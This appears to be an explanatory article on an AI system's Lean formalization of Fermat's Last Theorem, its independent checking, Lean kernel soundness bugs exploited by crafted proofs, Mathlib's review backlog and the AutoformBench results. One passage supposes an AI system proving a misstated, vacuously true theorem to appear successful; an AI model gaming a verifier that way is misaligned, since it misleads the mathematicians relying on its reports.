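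Kummer's proof works in the number field obtained by adding the p-th roots of 1 to the rational numbers. The class number of a number field measures how far unique factorization fails in it. A prime p is regular if it does not divide the class number of the field in Kummer's proof. The first irregular prime is 37, so the two proofs overlap and leave no gap.

Claude built on Mathlib throughout, and its opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project. It also adapted 106 of the finished proof's 60,474 files, with credit, from that project and the regular-primes project. Though few, these files include important material, such as part of the algebra behind R = T.

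### Checking the proof

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, nobody had checked the proof as a whole. The platform compiles each card separately and assumes that any other cards used in its proof are correct. Two cards that relied on each other, for instance, could both compile without either being proved. Half an hour after the run ended, Claude told the team to call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

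The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as one Lean project. The build fails if it contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem uses any axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which Mathlib also relies on. One axiom makes two statements equal when each implies the other, another lets you choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal when they are grouped into classes.

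Anthropic then ran two outside tools on the released files. Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in a short reference file and that the proof used no other axioms. It also rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another language, accepted every declaration. Anthropic had made small changes to nanoda for speed and published them.

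Buzzard later checked the proof too. He was at a music festival in Wales when Anthropic's email arrived, and took the sender for a crank. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from November, describes his attempts to compile the code. He put it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he ran the tests himself. The code compiled and comparator passed. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

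Buzzard wrote the November post as a guide to questions that people should ask about AI-written Lean. Before asking whether the code compiles, they should ask whether it states the right theorem. He gave this example:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 refute it. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove this version, so the error would be found. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If the author had required a, b and c to be less than 0, no natural numbers would qualify, and an AI system could prove the statement in a line or two without proving anything about Fermat's Last Theorem.

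Anyone can read Claude's theorem and confirm that it requires a, b and c to be greater than 0 and n to be at least 3. Other results are much harder to check this way. Buzzard noted that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib at the time. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

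### The Lean bugs of 2026

All these checks rely on software, and people found several serious bugs in Lean that summer. On 22 July, Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted, but it did not affect checks with comparator.

A worse bug surfaced after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, with no sorries in it, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to extracts quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check certain nested definitions fully. Lean's developers (2026) warned in their release note that someone could exploit this bug even against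 comparator. Nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate nanoda bug that had just been fixed.

Claude's proof was originally written in Lean 4.30, which is older than both fixes. Anthropic later moved it to version 4.33, which Lean lists as containing them. The move changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. If a proof had depended on either bug, the corrected kernel should have rejected it.

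A third bug came to light in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long, which Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The security company had found a text operation for which Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled code gave the whole original text. Using both results in a proof gives a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows. The kernel was not at fault. The trick works only if the proof relies on Lean's compiler, and Lean lists this reliance as a fourth axiom in the theorem's dependencies. Claude's proof has only the standard three, so it does not use the trick.

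Nobody can rule out a bug that both kernels share. But Claude's proof follows a published argument that number theorists have accepted for thirty years, so there is little reason to suspect that it passed only because of such a bug.

### What the intermediate theorems say

The checks establish Fermat's Last Theorem, but they do not show that the intermediate theorems match the famous results they are named after. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared a selection of these theorems with the original papers. One AI agent compared each chosen passage with the Lean code and listed the differences. A second agent then checked the list against the paper and the code, looking for listed differences that were not real and declarations the first agent had missed.

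Asher found close matches in some places and narrower versions in others. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically. One of their equivalent versions requires a nonconstant map to the curve from a modular curve X₀(N). Claude's definition instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting the curve's points modulo primes. A further theorem connects the two definitions, but Asher did not find it in the code. Where the paper requires two Galois representations to be the same, Claude's version requires certain coefficients to agree modulo p, and covers only Frey curves.

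None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error in the papers or in Lean. Since AI agents made the comparison and covered only selected passages, Asher may have missed a theorem that is there. But Claude agreed on the main point in its own assessment for Anthropic. It described its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles and Langlands–Tunnell as restricted, and cited the project's warning against presenting any of them as the general theorem.

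### Buzzard's challenges and his forecast

Taken literally, Buzzard's first challenge, to autoformalize Mazur's theorem, is still open, because the theorem covers every elliptic curve over the rationals and Claude proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. But Buzzard set the challenge because the proof needs integral models of modular curves. Claude worked with modular curves modulo p and formalized the hard part of Mazur's 1977 argument, so it overcame most of the difficulty he had in mind.

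It is not established whether Claude met the second challenge, which was to define moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties. The excerpts from the run mention abelian varieties with an action of a quaternion algebra and a level structure, which are special cases of PEL data. They do not show that Claude defined the moduli spaces as algebraic varieties over a number field, as Buzzard had asked, or constructed the universal abelian variety. Buzzard did not return to either challenge in his September post.

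On 8 April, Buzzard could not see a path to formalizing the whole proof by 2029, but Claude finished 131 days later. People had told him it would take less than a year, and they were right. He had expected definitions to be the obstacle, but Claude wrote definitions for Hecke algebras, Néron models, Jacobians of modular curves and much else that Mathlib did not have. It made the job easier by often defining only what was needed for a Frey curve. Buzzard had been thinking of definitions good enough for other people to build on, which a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not require.

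## What is left for the project to do, and does AI need its library?

Buzzard responded on Xena on 4 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the proof, in a post titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". He congratulated the company, whose proof completed Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 theorems, and explained why he still had work to do.

He wrote that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the result. Number theorists already believed the theorem, and as far as he could tell, Claude had followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing to it. He was excited about what the result meant for autoformalization. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as it appears and to make refereeing far less painful. He also looks forward to machines going through the Langlands program, where some papers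 rely on results "known to the experts", and flagging every incomplete argument. He would then find out whether his paranoia about that literature is justified.

Buzzard had promised the EPSRC that he would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. Claude's proof goes further than that, but Buzzard has two other promises left to fulfil. He is still adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and he still has to give the funder a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He guessed that Anthropic was unlikely to write one, because the company would consider its job done and had not formalized the modern proof.

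The project also has yet to prove its central theorem, a modularity lifting theorem. Claude proved modularity lifting only in the case that the 1995 argument needs, while the modern proof needs a version over larger number fields. Claude's work could still shorten the project's list of assumptions, because it covers the cases of Mazur's theorem needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. To use it, Buzzard would have to connect Claude's definitions to his own and let the project depend on a great deal of machine-written code.

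### What the eleven days cost

Buzzard had £1 million for five years, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in eleven days. Anthropic's announcement gives a token count but no price. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates $300,000 by pricing the six billion tokens that the agents wrote at $50 per million, the public rate for Claude Fable 5.1. That matches the bottom of the range that the textbook project's costs had implied in April.

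The Next Web points out that this figure is an illustration, not an actual charge. The true cost could be lower, because the model was internal and Anthropic runs it for less than the public rate. It could also be higher, because the figure leaves out the text that the agents read, the computers that compiled the Lean code, the failed attempts and the staff.

Anthropic's spending on tokens paid for one formal proof that built on Mathlib and parts of Buzzard's project, while the grant also covers the new definitions and the document.

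### Why the code cannot simply go into Mathlib

Claude's proof "is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept", according to Anthropic's timeline. People add to Mathlib through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer has to approve. Under Mathlib's contributor guide, pull requests should be small and self-contained, and the code should be general, fit the rest of the library and be easy to maintain. Many of Claude's theorems are special cases that apply only to Frey curves.

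The guide allows AI, but contributors must say which tools they used and how, and they must understand and vouch for all the code. It warns that otherwise a pull request may have negative value, because it leaves the real work to the reviewers. It also says that as of March 2026 AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that meeting them requires writing Lean by hand.

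Reviewers are scarce too. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, who is a Mathlib maintainer, says the library does not currently accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated submissions because most of them are poor. The same article puts the backlog at around 3,000 open requests, with more than 600 active in the review queue. Mathlib's guide gave just under 2,000 in September 2025, so the backlog has grown by about half in a year. The Quantum Milkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* attributes part of the growth to AI coding tools. At Mathlib's average growth rate up to April, admitting another 13 million lines would take about 49 years.

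Buzzard had considered a way round this in February, in *sloplib*, a thread on the Lean community's chat (Buzzard, 2026). He wrote that most maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib, and asked what the problem was. He needed a great deal of theory about elliptic curves for Fermat, and progress was slow. He thought AI tools could probably already develop a well-documented piece of it, such as the Tate curve, if people put up with badly written code and proofs ten times too long.

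Later that month, Johan Commelin argued in another thread that AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished, so other projects should test it heavily in real use before Mathlib considers adopting any of it. Commelin and Kim Morrison have also proposed a separate library called "merely true", which would require only that its contents be correct, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation.

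### Whether anyone will use it

On 16 October Buzzard, Commelin, Morrison and four other experts published a joint post that was much less enthusiastic about Claude's code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal code is "not worth much if nobody uses it". Its example is sphere packing, where Math Inc used AI in February to formalize Viazovska's results while another team was already working on them. That team carried on with the 8-dimensional case and tried to clean up the AI-written code, but found this more trouble than it was worth. They threw the code away and wrote a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. Sidharth Hariharan, who works on the sphere packing project, made a similar distinction in an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026). Its outline describes the team's task as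 "canonising a verification".

Avigad and colleagues put the Fermat proof in the same category and write that it "probably has little ongoing value". Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so checking them gained little. The value has to come from how people use the code afterwards, such as to generalize a theorem, notice a connection or find a better definition. They also claim that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a second attempt harder.

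The sphere-packing example supports the first claim better than the second. One team discarded code it could not use, but that doesn't show lasting damage to a field. The example may also be out of date. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor formalizes his own papers with AI. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), a guest post on Buzzard's blog, he writes that AI-written Lean was "extremely poor quality" in February but had improved dramatically by November.

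The joint post also seems to contradict what Buzzard had told Anthropic about the Fermat proof, that AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". His reason was that the proof is multi-layered. Claude had built tens of thousands of theorems on top of one another and the structure held, so one AI-written proof can safely rest on another. But mathematicians are unlikely to want to build on this particular code, because its theorems are narrow and anyone who relied on it would have to keep repairing it, as Anthropic did when it moved the proof to a newer version of Lean.

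Anthropic's argument for large-scale formalization of mathematics relies much less on reuse. Anthropic hopes that formalization will reduce referees' work and catch errors like the critical gap in Wiles's proof. A reviewer found that gap in 1993, two months into an intensive check, and Wiles needed a year to fix it. Anthropic expects people to publish formal proofs alongside papers. It does not want formal proofs to replace readable explanations, but it thinks they may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics.

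Anthropic sells the models that would do this work, but Avigad and colleagues largely accept the point for new results. One example is OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean version did much to persuade people that it was correct. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reported on Xena that by 12 November three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers are not many, but formalization should catch this kind of mistake. Formalization only works if the code states the right theorem. One paper in the release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

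So the joint post is persuasive about Fermat's Last Theorem, but less persuasive about papers that may contain errors. If an AI system formalizes a shaky paper in the Langlands program and finds a gap, that is useful even if nobody opens the code again. In September, Buzzard was hoping for exactly this.

### What AI gains from a library

Claude wrote many of the definitions it needed for Fermat, so it did not have to wait for Buzzard to put them in Mathlib. A curated library might still make such work easier or cheaper. The best evidence on this comes from a benchmark that researchers at Meta and elsewhere published on 26 November.

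*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course materials. The researchers chose material that Mathlib did not directly cover but that was close enough to it for an agent to make progress. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each statement in Lean, along with the definitions needed to state it, and a second expert reviewed the result. The AI system received this code and the textbook's proof, and had to produce a complete Lean proof, adding whatever definitions and lemmas it needed. It could search Mathlib and run Lean but had no internet access, and it could spend at most $200 on each task. Comparator and nanoda checked the answers.

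| Model | Tasks solved, out of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 |

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and none solved 59. Success depended mainly on how much missing theory a model had to build, and the field of mathematics made little difference. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, 93% used extra lemmas and 73% introduced new definitions. This supporting material made up about 94% of the code that its proofs relied on. The longer Astra's solution was, the fewer other models tended to solve the task.

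This suggests that a good library would save AI systems a lot of work, because each agent in the benchmark had to build its own small one. But every agent had the same version of Mathlib, so the results do not measure how much a larger or better-curated library would help. They also provide little evidence about whether agents can build such a library, because each task was separate. Arnal and colleagues name reusable theory, shared across related results, as the next thing to test. They caution that code which passes their checks may still fall short of Mathlib's standards.

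When they took away the textbook in another experiment, Opus 5 solved 200 tasks instead of 204, and Gemini's score also barely changed. They attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know. The result may not carry over to the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had no written reference in 2024. Feedback from Lean mattered far more. In a separate experiment with 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools but only 4 when it could not run Lean.

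With more time and money than the benchmark allows, people are getting much larger results. In April, Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, did not expect to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. By 4 October, he and his collaborators had finished five formalizations in two or three weeks, which he lists in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026). One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines of code. Another was a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. The five add up to 1.36 million lines, and he had also formalized two more papers, one of them in over a million lines. The seven formalizations together contain more code than all of Mathlib did in April.

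His method resembles Anthropic's on a small scale. One agent manages up to twelve others and maps out the proof as a graph. It has the main statements written in Lean and frozen so that the others cannot change them. Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and better models repair the rest. He recommends $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, and has several of each. His setup also includes Mathlib, which Taylor gives as his main reason for using Lean. These mathematicians rely on the existing curated library, but they have not had to wait for people to extend it to their fields.

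AI systems have also begun to build on libraries written by AI. By November the company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the test that Buzzard suggested for autoformalization in early 2025. The statement of the theorem uses Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and other AI systems review. Buzzard looked at the statement for his November post on Xena. The file imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. He wrote that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

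Buzzard could check Fable's July proof about group schemes quickly because its statement used only concepts from Mathlib. The clearest reason to add his definitions to Mathlib is therefore that, although AI systems can write their own, mathematicians can know what a system has proved only if they trust the definitions it used.

### What the project is still for

Buzzard remained optimistic through the autumn. He wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) on 1 October that he woke up every morning excited about the future of his field, though many of his colleagues were upset. One postdoc he knew was thinking of leaving research. A PhD student who had been stuck on a lemma wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt.

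He took the complaint about understanding seriously. He said the deepest AI proofs typically came with a badly written paper or none at all, and cited an example from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. The people who found an elliptic curve of rank 29 (rank measures how many independent rational points of infinite order a curve has) explained geometrically how they had built it, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations.

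Buzzard also described the dispute over results that OpenAI had obtained with an internal model but not yet published. A group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, had refused to endorse this practice and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. He listed their appeal under "bargaining", one of the stages of grief, but said he did not mean the list as criticism.

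All this makes the document he promised the EPSRC more valuable than it looked in 2024. Anthropic published a written walk-through of Claude's proof and web pages for browsing it, but they cover the 1995 argument. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer writing in a personal capacity, makes a related point in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that people who formalize mathematics come to understand it better, and that their formalizations record that understanding.

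According to the joint post, Buzzard had no intention in October of ending his project. Mathlib's review queue has an "FLT" label for contributions that move the project's code into Mathlib. Imperial also hosts the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them. This continues the search for missing definitions that Buzzard began in 2025.

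AI may overtake Buzzard again. According to Alonso's (2026) summary of the joint post *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Buzzard and his six co-authors estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. Three years from the post is October 2029, a month after Buzzard's grant runs out. They want mathematicians to keep contributing to Mathlib, to support AI-written libraries such as Tau Ceti, and to control the tools through a non-profit platform.
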